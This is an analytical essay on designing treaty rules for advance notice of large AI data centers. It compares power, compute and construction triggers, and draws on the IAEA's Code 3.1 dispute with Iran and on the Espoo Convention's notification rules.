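# When a state should have to give advance notice of a planned AI data center

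## What advance notice means and how an AI data center gets built

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. The largest need as much electricity as a big city. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the demand of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with that of Seattle. *Advance notice* is information that one state gives other states, or an international body, about a facility before it operates. An international agreement on AI might require states to give such notice of large data centers. No known treaty requires it for AI data centers, though older treaties require comparable notice for nuclear plants and for projects that may pollute a neighbour's territory.

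Anyone drafting a notice requirement has to choose its *trigger*, the quantity or event that creates the duty to give notice. If the trigger is a quantity, the *threshold* is the level at which the duty begins. The *lead time* is the time between the notice and the first operation of AI chips at the site, and it largely determines how useful the notice is.

With a year or more of notice, a foreign government can ask who owns the site, who will rent it and how many chips it will hold, and can follow up if the answers are inconsistent. It can also negotiate access for inspectors, which takes time when the owner has trade secrets to protect. If the agreement provides for monitoring equipment, such as power meters or cameras, technicians can install it during construction. Installing it after start-up may mean switching off machines in the middle of a job, at a site like Abilene that Epoch AI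 estimates costs about $32 billion to build and equip. The owner will resist that, and the owner's government probably will too.

Satellite images already reveal some AI data centers. Chips packed this densely need cooling equipment that has to stand outdoors, so a building with rows of giant chillers beside it is probably a data center, according to Epoch AI. Its public tracker, built from satellite images and permit files, covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That leaves more than half the capacity uncovered. The chillers are also installed late, as the buildings come into operation. Images of a building don't show who its tenant is either, and Epoch AI says that even after construction outsiders often don't know for sure who is using the computers inside.

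The main objection to giving notice is secrecy, because a government may not want rivals to have a list of its most valuable computing sites. The objection is weak for the location of a very large site, which will become known anyway. It is stronger for the chip count, the customers and the layout, but a notice need not contain all of those.

### From the builder to the state, and from the state to others

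Treaties bind states, but companies build most AI data centers, so notice has to be given in two steps. First, a domestic law requires the builder to tell its own government. Then the government tells the other parties to the agreement.

Reporting to the government and then to other states takes time. Suppose the law gives the builder 60 days from the start of construction to report, and the treaty gives the government another 60 days to pass the report on. If both use all the time allowed, the other states learn of a two-year project about 20 months before it is finished. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so under the same rule the other states would have learned of it two days before it was finished.

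The first step can also fail. In the United States, a county planning office may have the zoning file, a utility may have the power application, and a state agency may have the air permit, while the national government has none of these records unless it asks for them. A national government cannot pass on information it has never collected, so a treaty duty to give notice needs a domestic law that requires reporting. When the government itself is the builder, as with a military site, the first step is trivial, and notice depends on whether the government is willing to take the second step and share the information.

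A data center may stand in one state (the *host state*) while the company that owns, runs or equips it is based in another (the *home state*). An agreement has to settle whether the host state, the home state or both give notice.

### The stages of a project

Large projects go through roughly the same stages everywhere, though builders work on several stages at once and sometimes change their order. The durations below are rough estimates for a big site on undeveloped land in the United States, and some projects fall well outside them.

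| Stage | Rough duration | Documents it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Site control | 3–12 months | Option or purchase contract, lease, deed, rezoning file |
| Connection request | 6 months to 3 years, sometimes longer | Application with the megawatts wanted and the date, grid study, supply agreement, deposit |
| Permits | 3–18 months | Zoning decision, building permit, environmental review, air permit |
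| Financing | 3–12 months | Loan agreement, lease with the future tenant, securities filings |
| Chip orders | 3–12 months from order to delivery | Purchase orders, invoices, export licences |
| Ground-breaking | A date, after which construction runs for months to about two years | Contractor's notices, inspection records, satellite images |
| First power | A date | Utility's approval to switch on, meter readings |
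| Chip installation | Weeks to months per building | Delivery and inventory records, test reports |
| Expansion | Repeats much of the above | Amended permits, new connection requests |

Site control means that the builder has a legal hold on the land, often only an option to buy it. This stage is cheap, and builders frequently go through it in the name of an obscure subsidiary, so paperwork exists but doesn't reveal who is behind the project.

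The *connection request* is the builder's application to a utility or grid operator to supply the new site. It is usually the first document that gives a figure for the project's size. The grid operator then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and if they can't, the builder waits for new ones. This wait is the main reason the range in the table is so wide, and it leads many builders to use *on-site generation*, meaning power plants at or beside the data center, with or without a grid connection. The plan at Abilene was to start with on-site gas turbines and connect to the grid later.

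The air permit is the most informative of the permits. Turbines and backup diesel generators emit pollutants, and under Title V of the US Clean Air Act, a site that emits more than 100 tons a year faces heavy permitting requirements. Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit after running for a few hours. The builder therefore has to list its machines. Plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 emergency diesel generators. An engineer can use a list like that to make a fair estimate of the site's electrical load.

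Financing and chip orders give better evidence of the site's purpose, but nearly all of it is private. A lease identifies the tenant, and a purchase order is the first document that has to specify the chip. Governments see these papers only if the company has public investors, the chips need an export licence, or a law requires their disclosure.

The project is visible from ground-breaking on, because the buildings go up in the open and several thousand people may work on the site (Abilene had about 3,000 in July 2025). Each building then gets power and chips in turn, so a campus can have chips running in one hall while the next is still a concrete slab. Lead time should be measured to the start of operations in the first hall, because a government that waits for the whole campus to open will be a year late.

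The stages before ground-breaking overlap, and together they commonly take one to three years. Waiting for a grid connection can lengthen that, while moving into an empty factory that already has a power line can cut it to a few months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so for an ordinary large project, somewhat more than half of the possible warning time may be taken up by paperwork that other states never see.

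Plans also shrink. Crusoe, which is building the Abilene campus, cut its Goodnight project, also in Texas, from seven buildings to as few as three or four. If the United States had given notice based on the original plan, it would have described a site about twice as large as the one Crusoe now plans to build.

### Four triggers and three tests

Four candidates for the trigger come up again and again.

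*Power capacity* is the electricity the site can use, in megawatts. It can mean *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone, or *facility power*, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and the site's other needs.

*Computing capacity* is how many calculations a data center's chips can do per second. It is often measured in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit, but some speed up more than others, so the number of H100-equivalents depends on the number format. If an agreement doesn't specify the format, a data center near the threshold could be above it in one format and below it in another.

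A *connection request* triggers the duty to give notice when the builder applies for power. A *construction milestone* triggers it when the builder reaches a physical stage, such as breaking ground, laying the first foundation or first receiving power.

A workable rule will probably combine a measure of size, such as megawatts or H100-equivalents, with an event, such as a connection request or ground-breaking. A treaty that covers "sites above 100 megawatts" still has to fix when a planned 100 megawatts counts, while a rule based on an event with no minimum size would cover every new supermarket. A workable rule will also need an *aggregation rule*, which sets out when several buildings or sites count as one facility. Otherwise, a builder could split a project into two halves that each stay under the size limit.

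How good a trigger is depends on how it does on three tests.

1. How early does it fire? What counts is the lead time left for the other states after both steps of notice.
2. How many relevant sites does it miss? A site is relevant if it will hold as much AI computing capacity as the agreement is meant to cover. A site with its own gas turbines and no grid connection would escape a rule based on connection requests.
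3. How many false alarms does it raise? A false alarm is a notice about a site that never opens, or that opens with no AI chips to speak of.

The first test conflicts with the third because early documents describe intentions, and builders are known to request power for sites they never build. Chip deliveries are far better evidence, but they come only weeks or months before start-up. The second test also conflicts with the third, because a lower threshold misses fewer AI sites but includes more warehouses of ordinary servers. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of ordinary servers commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of current AI chips draws more than 100. Power density could therefore distinguish the two kinds of site in principle, but it can't be calculated from total megawatts alone.

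I would weigh a missed site more heavily than a false alarm, because a missed site defeats the purpose of the agreement. A false alarm only takes up an afternoon for some officials, at least while false alarms are few.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as data centers grow. According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. At those rates, the power record grows about fivefold in two years and the computing record about elevenfold. Many more sites would then exceed a threshold that only the world's largest site could reach at signing.

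### From chips to megawatts

Anyone who wants to compare a threshold in chips with one in megawatts needs a conversion:

facility power = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × overhead ratio

The middle term is easy to underestimate because the other parts of a server, such as processors, memory, fans and network cards, also draw power. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, but NVIDIA gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its DGX H100, a server that holds eight of the chips, which comes to 1,275 watts per chip. The overhead ratio, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is facility power divided by IT power. A reasonable range for a modern site is 1.1 to 1.4.

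For 100,000 H100s, IT power is 100,000 × 1.275 kilowatts, or 127.5 megawatts. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, facility power is 153 megawatts. Across the range of ratios, it is between 140 and about 180 megawatts. Multiplying the number of chips by 700 watts gives only 70 megawatts, less than half the facility power.

This site would be above a 150-megawatt threshold if the threshold refers to facility power, but below it if it refers to IT power. If the treaty doesn't define "power", it will be unclear whether the state has to give notice of these 100,000 chips. The treaty could also use actual consumption, which is lower because servers rarely all draw their maximum at once.

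The conversion also applies to only one chip model. Epoch AI describes a newer NVIDIA rack in which 72 chips draw a little over 100 kilowatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. That is close to the H100 figure, but each newer chip does considerably more work, so a limit in megawatts allows more computing with each generation of chips.

### Where diplomacy stands

Few countries can power many of these sites. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5% of power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about half in France and 90% in Britain. If the United States and China agreed to give each other notice, their agreement would cover a large share of the data centers that matter, and the two governments do talk about AI.

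In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping made it a standing dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both texts cover risks, benefits and incidents but don't mention planned data centers. The Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement gave little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan,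 2026) notes that the White House had not defined an incident.

Officials use an incident channel after something has gone wrong, but they could also use it to send advance notice. The larger obstacle is political. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". That objection would apply to a duty to notify an international body, but it might not apply to a bilateral exchange of notices.

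Before the next exchange, due in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, amid a dispute over chip exports that Ng (2026) describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent later described a narrower agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for AI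 to remain under human control. Neither account mentions notice of data centers. The two governments have also not explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved that week to tighten export controls by further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

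Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands. The second and third could in time support a duty to give notice, but the announcement does not propose one. It mentions data centers once, in a passage on a domestic cyber security bill that would impose tougher rules on them.

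## Iran and the nuclear rule on reporting planned facilities

The existing rule most like a duty to give advance notice of AI data centers applies to nuclear plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, check that they don't divert uranium or plutonium to bombs. Each state signs a *safeguards agreement* with the IAEA. A second, more technical document, the *subsidiary arrangements*, sets procedures and deadlines. Code 3.1 of that document sets when the state must give the IAEA *design information*, a description of a facility that covers its purpose, capacity, layout and location.

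The IAEA has used two versions of Code 3.1, its rule on reporting planned facilities. The first sets the deadline a fixed time before nuclear material arrives, while the second requires a state to report once it decides to build. Iran has twice accepted and then dropped the second version, which is stricter. The dispute provides two decades of evidence on how the decision to build works as a trigger for reporting.

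### The two versions of Code 3.1

Under the original version of the rule, a state normally had to send design information at least 180 days before a new facility was due to receive nuclear material, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*. The state could therefore build nearly the whole plant without telling anyone. Inspectors then had six months to study the design, agree on places for cameras and seals, and install them in an almost finished building.

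After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly building plants to enrich uranium for a bomb. (Enrichment raises the share of the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.) This exposed a weakness in the 180-day rule, which gave the IAEA no right to be told about such a plant while it was being built. In 1992 the Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee the agency, approved a modified version that requires a state to start reporting when it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The state must provide more information as the design develops, and the old deadline is now the last of several.

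| Stage | What the state supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build, or official authorisation | Preliminary design information | As soon as the earlier of the two happens |
| Project definition and preliminary design | Fuller design information as engineers work it out | Early in each phase |
| Run-up to construction | Completed questionnaire, using the construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
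| Construction and commissioning | Further detail and changes | Early in each phase |
| Run-up to operation | Completed questionnaire for the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |

The modified version adds years of notice for a reactor, which can take five to ten years from decision to first fuel. Data centers take much less time to build. xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, so a report required 180 days before start-up would have been due about two months before construction began.

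Code 3.1 covers every reactor and enrichment plant, however small, which is workable because few states build many of them. A data center rule needs a size threshold, and also an aggregation rule that limits the combined size of the facilities below it. Nuclear law has an early example of an aggregation rule. The IAEA's safeguards rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), exempt material produced in a reactor of less than 3 thermal megawatts, but only while all such reactors in the state total no more than 6 megawatts.

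Conversions of existing facilities need a rule too. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require a nuclear operator to report a "repurposed facility" as soon as the operator decides on the change. The term covers a change in a plant's purpose or type, the category of its nuclear material, its design capacity or its maximum inventory. A similar clause in an AI agreement could cover a warehouse of ordinary servers that its owner decides to refit with AI chips, which may involve little new construction.

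### Iran's first retreat, and Fordow

Iran accepted the modified version in a letter of February 26, 2003, according to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009). The world had recently learned of Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz, according to a 2015 commentary on the website South Asian Voices. On March 29, 2007, days after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran wrote that it would go back to the 180-day rule. The IAEA maintained that the change needed both sides' consent.

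The change immediately affected two projects. Iranian officials had publicly announced a power plant at Darkhovin, but Iran sent no design information for it. Iran also stopped sending updates on the IR-40, a research reactor it was building at Arak, and turned inspectors away, arguing that the older rule made a visit unjustified so early in construction. The IAEA's legal adviser disagreed. Code 3.1 governs when a state sends design information, but the right to check that information on site comes from Article 48 of Iran's safeguards agreement and applies at every stage of construction.

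In a letter of September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, France and Britain publicly revealed the plant. US officials said that their intelligence services had watched the site for years, and that Iran had reported it only because it realised they knew about it. Inspectors who visited in October found construction well advanced but no centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran planned to start operating the plant in 2011.

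Iran's letter was early under the original version of Code 3.1 but late under the modified version. Nobody could establish how late, because the parties disagreed about when Iran had decided to build. Iran said it chose the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, and that earlier work there was for general-purpose shelters against air attack. Several IAEA member states alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The IAEA reported in November 2009 that satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

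Iran's legal position depended on when it decided to build the plant. If it decided in the second half of 2007, after the March letter, then on its reading the 180-day rule applied and it had done nothing wrong. If it decided in 2006, it was still applying the modified version, and its silence would have been a breach even on its own account. The images could not show when Iran made the decision, because a tunnel looks the same from above whether it is meant for a shelter or a centrifuge hall.

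### From the 2015 deal to the Isfahan plant

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany and Britain to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. It also agreed to apply the modified Code 3.1 again. When the deal took effect on January 16, 2016, the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran ended, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). The United States withdrew in May 2018, and on February 23, 2021, Iran stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 for the second time.

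The IAEA has since had to learn of planned Iranian reactors from public announcements. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organisation indicated on its website that it had chosen the locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. That November Mohammad Eslami, the Iranian vice-president who runs the organisation, said that excavation for the main building of a reactor called the IR-360 would start "in the coming days". A state decides to build a reactor before it excavates for one, so under the modified version Iran already had to give the IAEA preliminary design information, whereas the original version required nothing until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), which the IAEA circulated, Iran replied that it had supplied general information about its plans and would send the rest "in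 due time".

On June 12, 2025, the Board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Eslami described as already built. The IAEA asked for immediate access, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the visit never took place (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attacks on June 22.

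If Eslami was right, Iran gave notice of the Isfahan plant after building it, years later than the modified version requires. The notice was also nearly useless to the IAEA, which 17 months later, in November 2026, still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan that the attackers had bombed, though a senior diplomat said its location was unknown.

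Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the modified Code 3.1, according to the IAEA's February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The agency repeated this in June. In September, its Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the move and hold vetoes.

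According to Al-Monitor (2026), the finding of non-compliance concerns uranium traces at undeclared sites that Iran failed to explain. Late notice was not the main charge. States deciding whether to ignore a notice rule will have noticed that Iran went more than five years without providing early design information, and that this did not by itself bring it before the Council.

### Whether a state can go back to the older rule alone

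The IAEA bases its legal argument on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows the two sides to change the subsidiary arrangements only by agreement. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003, the IAEA never agreed to return to the earlier one, and the safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending a provision unilaterally. The IAEA repeated this reasoning in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), where it also said that Iran's decision significantly reduced the agency's ability to verify that the program is peaceful.

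In the dispute over Fordow, Iran argued that the modified version of the code did not bind it because its parliament had never ratified it, and in 2011 an Iranian official called the code "merely a suggestion", according to South Asian Voices. The ratification argument is weak because the code is part of the subsidiary arrangements, which are working documents that a government and the IAEA settle between themselves. Article 39 lets them do so without amending the safeguards agreement. Iran had also applied the modified version for four years before it stopped.

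More recently, Iran has argued that the modified version was one of several voluntary confidence-building measures in the 2015 deal. It says that after the United States left and the European parties failed to deliver the promised sanctions relief, it used its right under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal to stop performing its side, and returned to the obligations of its safeguards agreement alone. Iran has a reasonable case if the obligation began in 2015, but the IAEA dates it from 2003, and the 2003 letter supports the agency.

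The IAEA's own legal adviser gave Iran some support on how serious the breach was. Article 42 of the safeguards agreement requires design information only "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. The adviser told the Board in 2009 that the agency had accepted the 180-day version of the rule as satisfying Article 42 for some 22 years. Iran's return to that version therefore violated the subsidiary arrangements, but it was hard to call it a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The adviser was more critical of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors at Arak, which contradicted the agreement's text.

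The Board has since become firmer. It stressed that Iran is legally obliged to apply the modified version in a resolution of June 10, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), which has the same title as the Director General's report. It also cited a 2010 Security Council resolution that requires the same thing. That resolution lapsed under the 2015 deal. The Board regards it as back in force since September 2025, but Iran disputes this.

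The argument over Articles 39 and 42 suggests that an AI agreement should define the trigger for giving notice in the treaty itself. If the main text only requires notice "as early as possible", a state that ignores a technical annex can still claim to be honouring the treaty. A threshold in megawatts or H100-equivalents may well belong in an annex, because annexes are easier to update and chips improve every year. The treaty should also specify what happens to the duty if another party withdraws or stops keeping its promises, because Iran and the IAEA have argued over this for years.

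### The decision to build as a trigger

No other trigger can give more warning than the decision to build, because every permit, contract and foundation comes after it. Its weakness is that outsiders have trouble dating a decision made in a meeting. At Fordow, they had satellite images, intelligence from several governments and, eventually, inspectors inside the facility, but they still could not determine when Iran had decided to build it. They would have needed minutes, budgets or dated drawings, all of which Iran controlled.

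A rule that requires a report 180 days before start-up gives less warning than one triggered by the decision to build, but it makes a violation easier to prove. Before start-up, only the builder knows the schedule, so nobody else can tell that a report is due. Afterward, anyone who learns the opening date can count back 180 days and check whether the state reported on time.

A company's decision is harder to date than a government's. A developer may buy an option on land in January, ask for power in March, win board approval for one building in June and sign a tenant for the other seven a year later. Any of these steps could count as the decision, so the developer's lawyers could plausibly argue for the last one. The developer may also be truthful in saying that it hasn't decided yet, and a rule that required notice at its first serious plan would produce many notices for data centers that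 are never built.

The modified version also covers the decision to *authorise* construction, which is easier to apply to data centers than the decision to build. An authorisation usually comes from an official body and has a date. For data centers, the equivalent would be a zoning decision or a building permit, and environmental law ties duties of notice to similar official approvals. The permit may come a year or more after the private decision to build, but the government has a copy of it.

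An AI agreement could combine the two by requiring the state to give notice once the builder decides, and presuming that the decision has been made no later than the first of several dated events: a public announcement, a permit, a signed construction contract, or a physical milestone that satellites can observe, such as ground-breaking. The IR-360 shows how this might work, because Eslami's announcement settled in one sentence a question that remained open for years at Fordow. A company that needs investors has even more reason to announce its plans. The presumption would help little with a secret military site, whose builder announces nothing and may not need a permit.

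### Notice and the fear of becoming a target

Iran's other objection is that states bombed the facilities it had declared. The IAEA assesses that the attacks of June 2025 affected eight of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities. Iran says the attacks also struck the Isfahan plant, which would make nine. One of the eight was the unfinished reactor at Arak, which contained no nuclear material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting on February 28, 2026.

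Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September it agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on new inspection procedures, and in November it declared that agreement terminated. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which let a state suspend a duty in some cases when performance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. He also pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons.

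The IAEA replied that safeguards duties continue. The Director General wrote to Iran on February 3, 2026, that cooperation under the agreement could not depend on the removal of perceived threats, according to the IAEA's February report. The agency offered to discuss ways of working that took account of Iran's security concerns. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Iran, China and Russia responded that full inspections required an end to the attacks and credible assurances against new ones, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026).

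Iran's argument is strong for the weeks of bombing, when no inspector could safely have entered Fordow. It is weaker for the long periods between strikes, and it does not apply to Code 3.1 at all. Iran could send a description of a planned reactor without anyone entering a bombed building, and it had stopped sending such descriptions in February 2021, more than four years before the first strike.

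There is little evidence that notice helped the attackers. Western intelligence services found Fordow before Iran declared it. At Isfahan, the bombing began the day after the declaration, and a 12-day air campaign takes more than a day to plan. Notice and inspection could still have given an attacker details that satellites can't, such as which hall holds the important machines, but no public evidence shows that the IAEA's information reached the attackers.

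The IAEA's rules forbid it to pass safeguards information to other states, with narrow exceptions, but Iran still worries about leaks. It complained to the IAEA about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program and asked the agency to protect confidentiality, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Both the Associated Press and Reuters had seen the agency's confidential November report on the day it went to member states. That report was a summary for diplomats and revealed much less than a floor plan would, but a government asked to hand over a floor plan will take the leak into account.

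An attacker could use a data center's location more directly than anything else in a notice, at least until construction reveals the site. An early notice could therefore give the planned capacity, the expected start date and the region, and leave the exact coordinates until ground-breaking. The coordinates would need a firm deadline, because the IAEA received the name of a plant at Isfahan without its exact location and still does not know where to send inspectors.

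The standard safeguards agreement lets a state keep especially sensitive design information, such as layouts, on its own premises, where inspectors can read it but not take copies. The IAEA proposed a similar arrangement for the Isfahan plant. If inspectors could not visit the site, they would examine the design at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran.

States can also pair notice with a promise not to attack the reported sites. India and Pakistan made this promise about their nuclear installations in 1988. Every January since 1992, through several armed clashes, they have exchanged lists of installations with their latitude and longitude. Each side chooses which installations to list, and neither inspects the other's, so the exchange proves little about what either has built. But it shows that two hostile governments will tell each other where sensitive sites are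 when the same agreement forbids attacking them.

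## The Espoo Convention on cross-border environmental harm

Under the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental impact assessment, a state that plans a potentially harmful project writes directly to its neighbours rather than reporting to an international agency, as it would under the nuclear rule. Governments from Europe and North America adopted the treaty in Espoo, Finland, in 1991. It took effect on September 10, 1997, and has 45 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991).

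The duty to notify applies only when a project is of a kind listed in Appendix I of the treaty and is likely to cause significant harm in another state. The current list has 22 entries, among them oil refineries, nuclear power stations, motorways and large dams. Some entries have a numerical threshold, while others rely on a word such as "major". The list covers every oil refinery, but a state doesn't have to notify anyone abroad about one so far inland that its pollution won't reach a border.

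### When notice is due

Article 3 requires the host state to notify its neighbours as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The notice describes the project and its possible effects abroad, identifies the decision the authorities will have to take, and gives a deadline for replying. The parties adopted a standard form for the notice in 1998, according to the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers the treaty. A neighbour that wants to take part receives the environmental report, its residents can comment, and the two governments consult. The host state must take the comments into account, but it makes the decision alone.

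Outsiders can check the date of a public announcement, unlike the date of Iran's decision to build Fordow. If a planning notice appears in a local newspaper in March and the neighbouring state is not notified until June, the newspaper is enough to prove the breach. But if the host never informs its own public, the deadline for notifying the neighbour never arrives. In a guide to the treaty, UNECE notes that the timing of notification also depends on when the authorities learn of the project.

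Finland's plan for an industrial zone at Tornio, 2.8 kilometres from the Swedish border, gives an idea of how much warning environmental law can provide. According to the Finnish Environment Institute's *Notification in accordance with Article 10 of the Protocol* (2026), Finland sent Sweden a preliminary notice on January 17, 2025. The formal notice followed on April 28, 2026, the day before the draft plan went on public display. Finland expects the plan to take effect at the beginning of 2028. If it does, Sweden will have had almost three years' warning.

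Finland gave this notice under a related treaty, the Protocol on Strategic Environmental Assessment, which covers plans and programmes instead of single projects. Zoning plans come early but are vague about what companies will build. The Tornio plan allows for hydrogen, methanol, metals and possibly a small nuclear reactor. A foreign government would learn very little about chips from a similar notice about a "technology park".

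### What a state can do if it hears nothing

Under Article 3(7), a state that has received no notice but thinks a listed project may harm it can ask the host for information. The host must then share enough for the two to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If they can't agree, either can take the question to an inquiry commission, made up of one expert chosen by each side and a president chosen jointly. The host can't block the inquiry, but the commission's opinion is only advisory.

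The commission is supposed to report within two months, or four at most. The first commission took nearly two years, long enough for a company to build a large data center. Romania asked for it in August 2004, over a shipping canal that Ukraine was dredging through the Danube delta, and the experts concluded in July 2006 that significant harm was likely.

The right is weaker for unlisted projects. Under Article 2(5), a state can request talks on whether to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed. The general criteria in Appendix III are whether the project is large for its type, whether its location is environmentally sensitive, and whether its effects are especially complex or serious. But both states have to agree, and the treaty provides no inquiry if the host refuses.

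### Data centers and the 300-megawatt threshold

Data centers are not on the list, but their power supply may be. Appendix I includes thermal power stations and other combustion installations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more. That figure refers to the heat from the burning fuel, only part of which becomes electricity:

electrical output = heat output × efficiency

A simple gas turbine or a diesel engine is roughly 40% efficient, so it reaches the threshold at 300 × 0.40 = 120 megawatts of electricity. A combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, is about 60% efficient and reaches it at 180 megawatts. With an overhead ratio of 1.2, the first plant could supply 100 megawatts of IT power, enough for about 78,000 H100s, and the second 150 megawatts, enough for about 118,000. This difference makes sense in a treaty about pollution, because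 the more efficient plant burns less fuel for the same electricity. But the threshold is an arbitrary measure of computing capacity, since two data centers with the same number and type of chips could fall on opposite sides of it if one had a more efficient power plant.

A company that runs its chips on its own gas turbines, as xAI has done in Memphis, could fairly easily reach the convention's threshold of 300 megawatts of heat. So could a company that takes all its power from the grid, because of its emergency generators. *Perusteltu päätelmä* (2026), from Finland's national permit agency, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, assesses a data center planned at Forssa in southern Finland. The smaller version of the project has six buildings, each with 54 to 81 megawatts of IT power, and 345 diesel generators. Each generator produces 2.5 megawatts of electricity from 6.1 megawatts of heat. Finnish law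 uses the same 300-megawatt threshold, and the agency put the generators' combined heat at 1,830 megawatts. Routine tests will run each generator for only about five and a half hours a year.

The 1,830-megawatt figure covers only 300 of the 345 generators, because the other 45 are spares. Leaving out the spares makes no difference at Forssa, but it could at a smaller site. Forty-nine generators of this size produce 299 megawatts of heat and 50 produce 305, so a builder with 55 could stay below the threshold by calling six of them spares.

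The threshold also covers data centers much smaller than Forssa. At Jokela, north of Helsinki, a planned site with 96 megawatts of IT power and 76 generators has to go through the same procedure, according to Lupa- ja valvontavirasto's *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2026). So for a site with full backup power, 300 megawatts of heat corresponds to very roughly 100 megawatts of IT power. German law has a similar effect because it requires an environmental assessment for a data center's emergency generators, though not for the data center itself, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Faster approval procedures for data centres*.

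A builder can avoid the threshold by installing fewer generators. Microsoft's plans for a data center in the city of Espoo included a version with generators at only one of its four buildings, and the company left the final choice for later, according to the regional authority's report (Uudenmaan ELY-keskus, *Perusteltu päätelmä*, 2024). AI training can do without backup power more easily than banking or hospital records can, because a training run can resume from its last saved state after a power cut. A rule based on generators could therefore miss the sites an AI agreement is meant to cover.

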